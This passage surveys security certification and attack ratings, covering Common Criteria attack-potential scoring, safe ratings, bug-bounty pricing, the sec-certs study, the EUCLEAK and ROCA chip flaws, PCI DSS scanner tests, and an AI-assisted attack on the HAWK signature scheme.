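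Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could get the keys through that software. The important keys were 112 bits long and consisted of two 56-bit halves. For compatibility with older systems, the device also handled 56-bit keys, which were short enough to find by trying every possibility. The software sensibly refused to export a 112-bit key under the protection of a 56-bit one. However, it did not bind the two halves of a key together, which allowed the following attack:

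1. The attacker has the device generate two 56-bit keys and works out both by brute force, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joins them as the two halves of a new 112-bit key.
3. The device accepts this as a strong key and uses it to encrypt its other keys for export.
4. The attacker, who knows both halves, decrypts them all.

Finding two 56-bit keys separately takes at most 2 × 2<sup>56</sup> = 2<sup>57</sup> guesses, while finding a 112-bit key takes up to 2<sup>112</sup>. Anderson and Fuloria say most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certificate covered only the hardware.

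An evaluator who searches public sources for known flaws can look up only the components they know about. If a router contains an outdated encryption library that the vendor hasn't listed, the evaluator may never check it. Nobody can write instructions for finding an unknown flaw, so Patel concludes that the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Even an evaluation meant to show resistance to highly capable attackers can miss a flaw. For example, researchers found the ROCA flaw in chips certified at high levels.

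*Assurance and Sustainability* uses invented figures to show why more testing by a defender may not be enough. Suppose an operating system has a million flaws, and a tester finds any particular one once in a billion hours on average. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours a year will find about 10 flaws. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 100,000, a tenth of the total. If the flaws are independent, the defender has a one-in-ten chance of having found any given flaw that the attacker knows, and a one-in-ten-billion chance of having found all ten. The defender does much better if a single change, such as switching to a memory-safe language, removes thousands of flaws at once.

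**Changes after certification.** Customers can take a product out of its evaluated configuration by changing a setting, even if they install no updates. For example, an administrator might enable an old encryption method so that one ageing computer can connect, then forget to switch it off. The certificate no longer applies, but nobody gets a warning. Patel recommends giving each device a command that reports whether it is still in the evaluated configuration, and some vendors already supply similar tools.

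That would not help with an online service whose software changes every day, because the evaluated version would be replaced long before a months-long evaluation finished. One alternative is to certify how the company develops its software and test a sample of versions, but no scheme has a method for doing this.

Certification reduces a laboratory's detailed findings to the word "certified", so most buyers learn much less about a product than the laboratory knows. For example, some devices can both receive and start encrypted connections. An evaluator can easily test how a device receives them by connecting from a laboratory computer and varying one setting at a time. The connections it starts are harder to test, because the device may not let the evaluator control those settings. They often get less thorough tests as a result, but a pass counts the same for both.

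The published documents contain some of this detail, but Patel says buyers rarely open them. A machine-readable certificate might include the exact configuration and how far the vulnerability search went. It is uncertain whether purchasing departments would use this information.

### Bad incentives and honest limits

Suppose a group of banks had to refund every victim of fraud and hired a laboratory to test payment terminals. The banks would have no reason to choose a lenient laboratory or accept a profile that left out known attacks. They would also want to read the report. But the laboratory would still run out of time before finding every flaw, and its results would apply only to the version it tested.

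A single test can be inconclusive even when the evaluator is honest. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows only that the connection closed, so the evaluator has to explain why in the notes.

Changing who pays the laboratories could therefore fix some of these problems, but others need better methods or more modest claims. The two kinds of problem can also make each other worse. No rule can specify how deeply to search for unknown flaws, so a laboratory that wants to please its client can stop early without breaking any.

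Anderson and Fuloria thought incentives were better in industrial control systems, because a plant's owner loses money if a saboteur damages it. The owner can still misjudge a certificate but has a strong reason to care whether it is accurate. The oil company Shell, for instance, agreed to promote a private certifier's tests in its purchasing requirements.

Most of the Cambridge group's evidence about incentives comes from individual cases. Anderson wrote that Common Criteria had not been satisfactory in any of the "half-dozen or so disputed cases" he had worked on. People generally call in an expert because something has gone wrong, so these cases show how evaluations fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

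### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits, of faking much of the process. The writer claims to work for one of Delve's customers. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that the company gave customers minutes of board meetings that never took place, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent nearly all its recent customers to two audit firms that approved the reports without real checks.

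The accusations draw on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of customers' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were reportedly identical in all 259 Type II reports in the leak, with the same word missing from one sentence.

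Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can choose their auditors. It says the material it allegedly filled in for customers consisted of standard templates.

The accusation and the denial are on record, but the alleged fabrication has not been established. IANS reports no lawsuit, criminal charge or court ruling.

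The textual analysis, if accurate, suggests that the reports had a common source, but this would not prove fraud. Auditors use standard wording, and a mistake in a shared template would appear in every report. Similar wording also cannot show whether an auditor examined the evidence behind each report. A more serious allegation is that someone wrote the conclusions before the observation periods ended, when no auditor could have known whether the controls would work for the whole period.

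According to DeepDelver's post, the writer's own company adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and closed deals with the help of a web page listing protections it did not have. If this is true, the company felt deceived by Delve but had also wanted the paperwork more than the security. The paperwork may not have protected it, since IANS warns that companies relying on flawed reports could themselves face liability.

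### Replies to the critics

The designers of Common Criteria knew that vendors might shop for lenient laboratories, so they had government agencies license the laboratories and review their work. Murdoch and colleagues call this safeguard "far from perfect" and knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. That could mean the threat of losing a licence was enough to keep laboratories careful, but Murdoch and colleagues also report strict laboratories losing business, which suggests otherwise.

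Governments may also have reasons not to punish a laboratory. In the late 1990s, Britain thought a French design for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, was insecure. A British laboratory then evaluated the French protection profile. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the British government could either accept the design or undermine confidence in its own licensing system, and it chose to accept.

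Nevertheless, the same standard can apparently produce quite different results depending on who enforces it. *Assurance and Sustainability* concedes that a committee of European intelligence agencies kept smart card evaluations honest for a while. It also describes German evaluations as extremely demanding and Hungarian ones as lenient, and says the German ones cost perhaps three times as much.

Standard profiles are another answer, because they give vendors less control over what laboratories test. Starting in 2015, companies, governments and academics wrote shared profiles for whole categories of product. Anderson thought that vendors had captured these as well, citing certified fax machines that behave as a fax machine should but do not encrypt faxes. Prescribed tests leave a lenient laboratory less room to cut corners, but a profile is useful only if it covers the attacks that matter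 to the buyer.

Publishing the results would help people like Eve. APACS said it knew of no credible scheme that made evaluation reports public, which was true of the full technical reports. But a Common Criteria certificate comes with a shorter certification report, from which a bank customer's expert could at least see which configuration the laboratory tested and what it assumed.

The British government had supported the shared profiles, but by 2017 it had decided that Common Criteria was neither necessary nor sufficient for security. It stopped licensing laboratories and approving certificates in 2019. It now promotes Cyber Essentials, a £300 check of basic security practices aimed at small and medium-sized businesses. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, the first companies to get certified were large firms such as banks and phone companies, which wanted the certificate for their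 due diligence records.

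## The case for measuring the effort needed to break a system

Laboratories rate safes by how long they withstand an attack. They give a sample safe to skilled testers with good tools and time how long it takes to break in. The rating does not depend on how the manufacturer runs its factory or files its paperwork. Firewalls have no such rating, but some security researchers want to rate computer products in a similar way, by the time, skill or money that an attacker needs.

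### Safes and locks

*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) argues that the safe industry defines its attackers much more precisely than computer scientists do. A safe's rating depends on which tools the attacker has, from hand tools to cutting torches and explosives, and on how long the safe resists them. It can also depend on whether the attacker leaves visible damage, which matters to someone who stores secret documents and needs to know if anyone has read them.

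In the United States, a safe in class TL-15 must resist an attack with tools for 15 minutes, and one in class TL-30 for 30 minutes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) also has classes for safes that resist torches, and for safes that testers attack over the whole body instead of just the front. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, as the retailer Safe and Vault Store explains, so a real burglary takes longer. According to Blaze, some government containers are rated at zero minutes against force, but opening one in the field may take an hour or more.

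The lock has its own rating. A Group 1 lock should resist an expert's attempts to work out the combination from the way the dial behaves for at least 20 hours. A Group 2M lock should last up to two hours, and an ordinary Group 2 lock is considered secure only against non-experts. Most commercial safes have Group 2 locks or worse. A buyer who compares the two ratings can see that a burglar would do better to attack the lock than the steel.

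Counting a lock's features would be much less useful than measuring the effort needed to open it. A three-number lock with 100 marks on its dial has a million combinations in theory. But some locks accept numbers that are slightly off, and manufacturers advise owners to avoid many combinations that don't look random. Blaze calculates that together these can leave only 22,330 combinations. A robotic dialler can try every effective combination on most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

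These ratings go out of date when tools improve. In *Locks and Alarms*, another chapter of his textbook, Anderson says a typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire crew with a modern angle grinder can get through in two. Bumping, which made some lock ratings obsolete, reduced both the time and the skill burglars needed. Specialists had known the trick for years, but better tools and a widely publicised Dutch paper from 2005 made it usable by unskilled people. It works on a type of lock that has about 70% of the American domestic market.

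*Assurance and Sustainability* reports that German insurance laboratories have been willing to withdraw certificates as attacks improved, while American ones seem reluctant, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. Standards can also add new attacks to the test. The 2012 European standard for safes, which Standards Malaysia adopted in *Secure storage units* (2014), introduced a test with explosive gas for safes in cash machines.

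Blaze concludes that a burglar could open a safe in less time than its rating indicates, because someone may invent a better tool. A burglar could also need more time, because burglars rarely work in conditions as good as a laboratory's. He considers the ratings useful mainly for comparing safes, but even a comparison can be wrong if a new tool cuts through one safe's steel but not another's.

### Attack potential in Common Criteria

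Common Criteria evaluators rate attacks on computer products by attack potential. They award points for what an attack requires, so a higher total means a harder attack. The points come from their manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each further month up to four months (13), 2 more for each of the next two (17), and 19 for anything beyond six months |
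| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Suppose a manufacturer claims that nobody can extract the master key from its electronic door lock. An evaluator manages to do so by measuring the lock's power consumption, and scores the attack as follows:

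| What the attack requires | Points |
|---|---|
| Three weeks of work | 4 |
| One expert | 6 |
| Design details known only to certain teams at the manufacturer | 7 |
| A few hours with fewer than ten locks | 1 |
| Specialised equipment for measuring power | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** |

The evaluator then looks up the total to see which level of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can still pass.

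| Points for the attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.5 |

At 22 points, the attack requires high attack potential. The lock can pass AVA_VAN.4, which covers attackers of moderate potential, but fails AVA_VAN.5. A product fails a level if even one attack within that level's range succeeds, however many others it resists.

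Now suppose someone posts the design details online. The points for knowledge of the product drop from 7 to 0, which lowers the total to 15. The attack now needs only moderate potential, so the lock fails AVA_VAN.4 as well. The score fell because the lock became easier to break, even though the lock hasn't changed.

Evaluators also search more thoroughly for weaknesses at higher levels. At AVA_VAN.1 they mostly look up known weaknesses in public sources. At AVA_VAN.2 they also analyze the product themselves, and at AVA_VAN.3 they focus that analysis on parts of the design that concern them. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they follow a plan to examine all the design evidence systematically.

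For a buyer worried about attacks, the AVA_VAN level is usually more informative than the overall assurance level. *Security certification considerations when choosing a secure product*, which the security vendor Trustonic wrote with a testing laboratory, points out that a smart card chip at EAL4 may be harder to break than an operating system at EAL7, because the chip's evaluation covers destructive attacks on the hardware.

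The points rank attacks by difficulty, but they are not a unit of effort like hours or dollars, so a 22-point attack is not necessarily twice as hard as an 11-point attack. An attack that takes seven months gets 19 points for time, and so would one that takes seventy years. The manual describes the points as "not mathematically proven" and lets national schemes adjust them. Flater, a researcher at NIST, similarly argues that vulnerability is a quality rather than a quantity, so it is usually nonsense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another.

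Scoring also takes judgement, even in the manual's example of a terminal that asks for a numeric code. Users must choose at least four different digits and avoid sequences such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. An attacker can try 60 an hour, so guessing the right one takes about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point, but an evaluator who counted 42 hours at the terminal as moderate access could give it 5. The terminal fails either way, but a four-point difference could change the result for a stronger product.

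A total score can also hide how much easier an attack is to repeat than to find. For hardware in tamper-resistant boxes, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, then adds the two. Once the first attacker publishes a script, later attackers only need to do the work of repeating the attack.

### Bug bounties and exploit prices

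Money is a simpler scale. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposes measuring a system by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already estimate what an attacker would have to spend using the best known method and the cheapest equipment. Schechter wanted software companies to find the figure by offering rewards for reported flaws, now usually called bug bounties.

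Suppose a firewall vendor offers $20,000 for every new flaw in its product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $20,000 would profit by reporting it, so the vendor can claim that its firewall costs at least that much to break. The vendor then offers $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's firewall, and someone accepts. A criminal could presumably have bought the same attack for $5,000, so the rival's firewall costs no more than that to break. The vendor has shown that its own product is stronger, at least until the rival repairs the flaw.

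Schechter suggests that a trusted third party confirm the purchase and keep the details secret, so that the vendor doesn't give its rival a free security test. To avoid overpaying for flaws in its own product, the vendor can start with a low reward and raise it gradually. A tester who can find a flaw for $3,000 may want to wait until the reward reaches $10,000, but someone else may claim the reward first.

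This scheme does not require the rival's cooperation, and it would give vendors a commercial reason to make products harder to break. It would also reward any method that raises the cost to break, such as switching to a memory-safe language or hiring better testers, without anyone having to decide in advance which was good practice.

The lower limit is less reliable than the upper one. A purchase proves that somebody could break the rival's firewall at that price, but a reward may go unclaimed just because few people looked. A spy who spends $5,000 finding a flaw may also prefer to use it rather than collect a $20,000 reward.

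A price also leaves out how often a thief can reuse the same flaw. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith) examines products that many organisations install, where one flaw can expose all those organisations. If an attack costs $20,000 to develop and each victim loses $100, a thief who robs one office loses money, but one who robs 500 takes $50,000. The risk also depends on how many people might want to attack, which *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) treats as separate from the strength of the software.

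Prices on the criminal market are harder to interpret. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) cites a report that Russian hackers had sold an attack on Windows for $4,000 to anyone who could pay. If they sold ten copies, they took in $40,000, so the price of one copy is a poor measure of what the flaw cost to find. The price also depends on demand. If more criminals want to attack Windows, it may rise even though Windows is no harder to break.

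In a Cambridge dissertation, Ozment considers using auctions to measure how hard flaws are to find. He also reports strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently discover the same flaws, so a vendor that buys a flaw and keeps it secret cannot assume that nobody else will find it.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers, and NIST was considering it as a standard. By July 2026 it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in model use.

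The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures HAWK relies on. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

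The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would have removed much of its advantage over other schemes. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk.

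Two years and 60 hours are not directly comparable, because two years is the length of the review, not the time people spent attacking HAWK. On the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that the attack used familiar tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He also thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Attacks could also be discovered late before AI. For example, SIKE, an earlier candidate for a NIST standard, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

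The case complicates any rating that treats expert time as scarce. If a model lets a proficient attacker do in five days what took an expert three weeks on the electronic door lock, time drops from 4 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 3. The total falls from 22 to 16, and the lock no longer passes AVA_VAN.4. If the design details have also leaked, the total is 9, and the lock fails every level. The points for time and expertise then depend partly on who can use the best models.

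Measuring effort in dollars works better here, because the total can include the price of using a model. The $100,000 for HAWK is an upper limit on the cost of finding that weakness with the tools of mid-2026. It doesn't include the researcher's time, and another search might have cost more or found nothing. The figure could fall quickly as models improve or become cheaper. A useful rating would therefore include its date, the model the testers used and how much they spent.

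AI could also make attack ratings more practical. Human experts who test two firewalls learn from the first test, but a laboratory can start the same model afresh on each with the same budget. The laboratory would have to repeat the test several times, since the model may abandon an idea in one run that it would pursue in another. It should also count only attacks that it can check. Anthropic could confirm its attack on HAWK-256 by running it. But when its model spent a week improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

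### Doubts about a general measure

*Assurance and Sustainability* suggests that a rough measure of assurance for a new product is whether enough capable, motivated people have attacked it, and raises the question of what counts as "enough". HAWK's reviewers were capable and motivated but still missed the weakness. A failed attack sets a limit only for attackers with similar skills, tools and time, and the 3/n rule for random tests cannot extend that limit to others. Regular retesting helps with ageing results, but someone has to pay for it and be willing to withdraw the certificate.

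Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave a more specific reason for doubt in 2006. Safe makers know roughly how steel behaves under a drill, but software is brittle, and a single flaw can let an attacker through a defence. Adding defences helps less than one might expect, because an attacker who buys a copy of the system can work on each of them separately. A burglar opening a lock with three ten-digit dials may need 1,000 tries if he has to get all three right at once, but at most 30 if he can feel when each dial is right. Bellovin thought software usually resembled the second case, and concluded that nobody could measure its strength until someone found a way to make the attacker's effort multiply with each added defence.

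In cryptography the effort often does multiply, since each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the number of guesses. HAWK was therefore one of the more favourable cases for measurement, yet the estimate for HAWK-256 was wrong by a factor of millions. Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans argue in *Measuring Security* that every security metric relies on assumptions and simplifications, and the estimate for HAWK assumed that nobody would find a better attack.

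Herley is also sceptical of general claims about security, but his reasoning partly supports attack ratings. He distinguishes assumptions about what attackers cannot do from assumptions about what they can do. One successful attack can refute a designer's assumption that nobody can break a scheme in fewer than 2<sup>64</sup> operations, but no number of years without an attack can refute a checklist's assumption that attackers can get hold of a company's password file. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) likewise proposes that researchers improve security claims by looking for counterexamples. The claim about HAWK was precise enough for Anthropic to disprove and for the designers to check, whereas a claim that a system "follows good development practice" seems hard to refute as conclusively.

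Herley's other objection, that attackers may choose a way in that the rating does not cover, is harder to answer. A burglar has no reason to spend three weeks extracting the master key from a door lock if an employee will hold the door open. Researchers have to study actual break-ins to find out whether products with better ratings suffer fewer of them.

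## Whether certified products and organisations are harder to break

If higher assurance levels mean stronger products, people should find fewer or less serious flaws in products certified at EAL5 than in those certified at EAL2. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic tested this in *sec-certs* (2023), using all the Common Criteria certificates they could collect. Their project also maintains a public database of certificates.

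### Matching certificates to known flaws

The researchers gathered 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria website. They used the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of publicly known vulnerabilities, to find flaws. Each entry names the affected vendor, product and version, but the wording often differs from the title on a certificate. The researchers wrote a program that matched a certificate to an entry if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough.

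Two researchers then checked the program's matches for 100 certificates and found that 89% were correct. They did not measure how many true matches the program missed, and they treat their count of flaws as a lower limit.

The program linked 362 certificates (88 active and 274 archived) to at least one flaw, which is about 7% of the total. It found only 684 of the certified products in the database, and 53% of those had a recorded flaw. Products often enter the database only when someone reports a flaw in them, so the true share could be well above 7% or well below 53%.

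About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. Some of the other 41% may never have affected the certified version, because the vendor could have fixed them before certification, but it is usually impossible to tell from the public documents whether this happened. The 59% figure excludes flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed during the evaluation, so it doesn't measure what share of flaws the laboratories catch.

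The most common types of flaw were much the same as in open-source software. Buffer overflows, a type of memory error that languages such as Rust mostly prevent, accounted for 892 of the 3,114 vulnerabilities.

### Assurance levels and later flaws

The researchers ranked products by assurance level and by the number of flaws made public while the certificate was valid, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that products at higher levels always had fewer flaws, and 0 would mean no overall tendency either way. The correlation was −0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

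The correlation between a product's assurance level and the average severity of its flaws, scored from 0 to 10, was −0.28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so the assurance level accounts for about 8% (0.28<sup>2</sup>) of the variation in the severity ranking.

The researchers repeated the calculation for individual requirements within the levels:

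| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity | Variation in severity ranking accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 | 8% |
| Range of items under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 | 12% |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 | 12% |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 | 11% |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 | 6% |
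| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 | 2% |

Janovsky and colleagues conclude that more rigorously certified products tend to have fewer and less severe flaws. Their figures somewhat support the claim about severity. The claim about the number of flaws depends on correlations of 0.08 or less, which are detectable only because the sample contains thousands of products.

The severity correlation is also less precise than it looks. Only products with at least one flaw have an average severity, and the reported p-value for the overall level implies a sample of about 200 products. With a sample that size, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.15 and −0.40.

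The table cannot show which requirements matter most. Version control predicts severity about as well as vulnerability analysis does, but higher assurance levels set stricter requirements for both, so a product that meets a strict requirement for one usually meets a strict requirement for the other.

Flaw remediation is the only row with positive correlations. Products whose vendors had procedures for handling reported flaws had slightly more flaws on record. The researchers did not count this as a finding because they tested only for negative correlations. A likely explanation is that vendors with such procedures publish more of the flaws they learn about, in which case a high count may be a sign of good practice.

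Several other differences between products could hide a benefit of certification or create a false one:

- **Scrutiny:** Popular products have more flaws on record partly because more people look for them.
- **Product type:** An operating system has far more code than a network switch, and so more places for mistakes. If vendors mostly certify operating systems at EAL4 and switches at EAL2, the higher level will look worse than it is.
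- **Time:** A product whose certificate is valid for ten years has longer to collect flaws than one whose certificate expires after three.
- **Scope:** The program counted flaws anywhere in a product, even in parts that the laboratory never examined. One certified network camera was evaluated on the assumption that no attacker could connect a device to its local network.

The researchers also left smart cards out of these calculations, which removed many of the products with the highest assurance levels. They had found only two distinct flaws in smart cards, affecting 23 certificates, and concluded that the industry does not normally report flaws to the database. The study had no uncertified products for comparison, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that certification makes a product safer.

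### The EUCLEAK flaw

Security chips undergo some of the strictest Common Criteria evaluations. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024), of the small French security company NinjaLab, describes how security chips from Infineon leaked secret keys through their electromagnetic signals. The affected chips include those in the YubiKey 5, a device people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in.

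A YubiKey proves its identity by signing a message with a private key, d, that should never leave the chip. For each signature the chip also picks a new random number, k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and anyone who learns k can calculate the private key from

d = r<sup>−1</sup>(ks − h) mod N

where h is a digest of the message and N is a public constant.

To produce s, the chip must calculate the inverse of k, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k and divided by N. Infineon's software did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. An antenna held over the chip could pick up that timing. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by a random number, but Roche believed this number was only 32 bits long, which would leave about 4 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search.

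An attacker would need the following:

- **Access to the device for a few minutes.** The attacker has to open the plastic case, and would have to repair it if the owner was not to notice. Roche did not investigate how hard the repair would be.
- **The victim's password**, if the website asks for one as well as the YubiKey.
- **Equipment costing about €10,000.** Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000 but thought a cheaper one would have been enough.
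- **Time to process the recording.** This took Roche about 24 hours, and better software could reduce it to less than one.

The attacker would then have a working copy of the YubiKey for one account, and would need a new recording for each further account. Roche advises people to keep using affected devices because they still protect against fake login pages, a much more common threat.

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. Severity scores are lower when an attacker needs physical access to the device. This is reasonable for most products, but a security chip is meant to protect its keys even from someone who has the device. The correlation between assurance levels and severity may therefore partly reflect the kinds of product that reach high levels, since flaws in those products may get lower scores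 even when they defeat the product's main purpose.

The flaw also shows how the database can mislead. The public record, reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), describes a flaw in Yubico's products and adds that other uses of an Infineon library "may also be affected". A program that matches records by vendor name could easily miss the certified Infineon chips. NinjaLab has asked for a change to the description.

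### How 80 evaluations could miss the same flaw

The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for about 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the two strictest grades of vulnerability analysis.

If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 missed it would be 0.9<sup>80</sup>, or about 0.0002. It is therefore much more likely that each evaluation had a lower chance of finding it, or that the evaluations tended to miss the same things. If they were independent, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper limit on the chance of detection at just under 4% per evaluation.

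But many of the evaluations were repeats, so the 80 certificates provide much less assurance than 80 fresh examinations would. Roche counts 77 certificates for 19 chip models, because Infineon had many models certified several times. Laboratories can also reuse earlier results, as TÜV did when it re-evaluated one of these chips in 2025. If each model counts as a single attempt, the probability of missing the flaw every time rises to 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.14.

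The evaluators may also have shared a mistaken belief. Roche quotes Aldaya, García and Brumley, who wrote in 2020 that the extended Euclidean algorithm was "considered safe in this context" as far as they knew, because nobody had published an attack on it. An evaluator who checked the chip against known attacks would have found nothing wrong, and having 80 evaluators would not have helped if they all relied on the same list of attacks.

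The flaw was hard to find from outside. Roche worked on it on and off for two years and at one point gave up. To learn how Infineon's software behaved, Roche had to buy a programmable smart card with a similar chip and load known keys onto it, whereas the laboratories could read the source code. Roche noticed early on that the calculation took a different amount of time on each run, and called this surprising for such a sensitive operation.

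The attack was much easier to repeat once the method was public. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that a team at the security company NCC Group repeated it in two weeks.

A simple design rule requiring every calculation on a secret number to take the same time, whatever the number, would have prevented the flaw even if nobody knew of an attack. Infineon's competitor STMicroelectronics says its certified products already calculated the inverse in constant time and are not affected. An evaluator with the source code could check directly whether a product follows this rule, much as they can check whether a program is written in Rust.

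This case cannot show how many flaws evaluations catch in general. EUCLEAK became public because the laboratories missed it, whereas a flaw that a laboratory finds usually stays in a confidential report. If each evaluation had only a 10% chance of catching a given flaw, about one in every 4,600 flaws would get through 80 independent evaluations. But Infineon's library is unlikely to have contained thousands of flaws like this one, so luck alone is a poor explanation for why the evaluations missed it.

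### What happened to the certificates

Roche told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon had a working fix by July. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's software with its own and released the new version in May. Owners can't install it on older YubiKeys, so those remain vulnerable.

On 2 October 2024, BSI (2024) certified repaired software for an Infineon Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys inside a computer. TÜV, which had evaluated earlier versions, also evaluated this one. BSI's web page describes the changes only as "optimizations and bugfixes". According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI confirmed that this was one of three new certificates for chips with the flaw repaired, and that it was still analysing other products.

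In August 2025, BSI (2025) also recertified four earlier versions of the software for the same chip. The hardware and software were identical to those it had certified in 2023, but BSI said it had to reduce the scope because of "recently acquired new knowledge". BSI does not name EUCLEAK, but all four versions are on Roche's list of affected products.

The new certificate covers only the process for installing an update, while the previous one covered all the functions in the protection profile for these chips. Both certificates have the same grade, EAL4 with flaw remediation and AVA_VAN.4.

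The narrower certificate makes sense because customers need a trustworthy way to install the repair. Once they install it, the new software's own certificate applies. But a buyer who looked only at the grade could not tell a chip certified to protect keys from one certified to update itself.

### ROCA and flaws in shared parts

Infineon's certified chips had another serious flaw before EUCLEAK. In 2017, researchers announced ROCA, a weakness in how Infineon's software generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. The keys had a recognisable pattern that made it practical to work out some private keys from the public ones without touching the device.

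It was also hard to tell from the certificates who was affected. Janovsky and colleagues explain that Estonia used a vulnerable chip in its national identity cards. A memo went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named another company's products. Estonia did not learn that its cards were affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. The researchers' program later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to them.

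Two certified parts can also be unsafe together. The Minerva flaw affected a smart card built on a certified cryptographic library. The library offered "secure" functions and "fast" ones, and according to its documentation, the fast ones had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's signals. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, but it didn't protect people who bought the card.

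### Online shops that passed PCI DSS scans

The most direct test for organisations comes from the payment card industry. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and hired companies to scan it for compliance with PCI DSS. A remote scan could detect 29 of the flaws, and 26 of those should have prevented the shop from passing under the rules.

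After each scan, the researchers fixed only what was required to pass and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. They did not name the companies because some contracts prohibit publishing test results.

| Scanner | Approved by the card industry's council | Price | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4, which share a system | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
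| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners passed the shop while it was still sending sensitive information without encryption. None found the flaws that let an attacker insert commands into the shop's database through the login forms. Approval was only a rough guide to a scanner's quality, even though the council supervises a test that scanners must pass to be approved.

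Some of these failures were technical. The researchers tried four general-purpose website scanners on flaws that the payment scanners had missed, and most of the flaws still went undetected. But some payment scanners were lenient about flaws they did find. Several passed the shop even though they had detected that its database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure.

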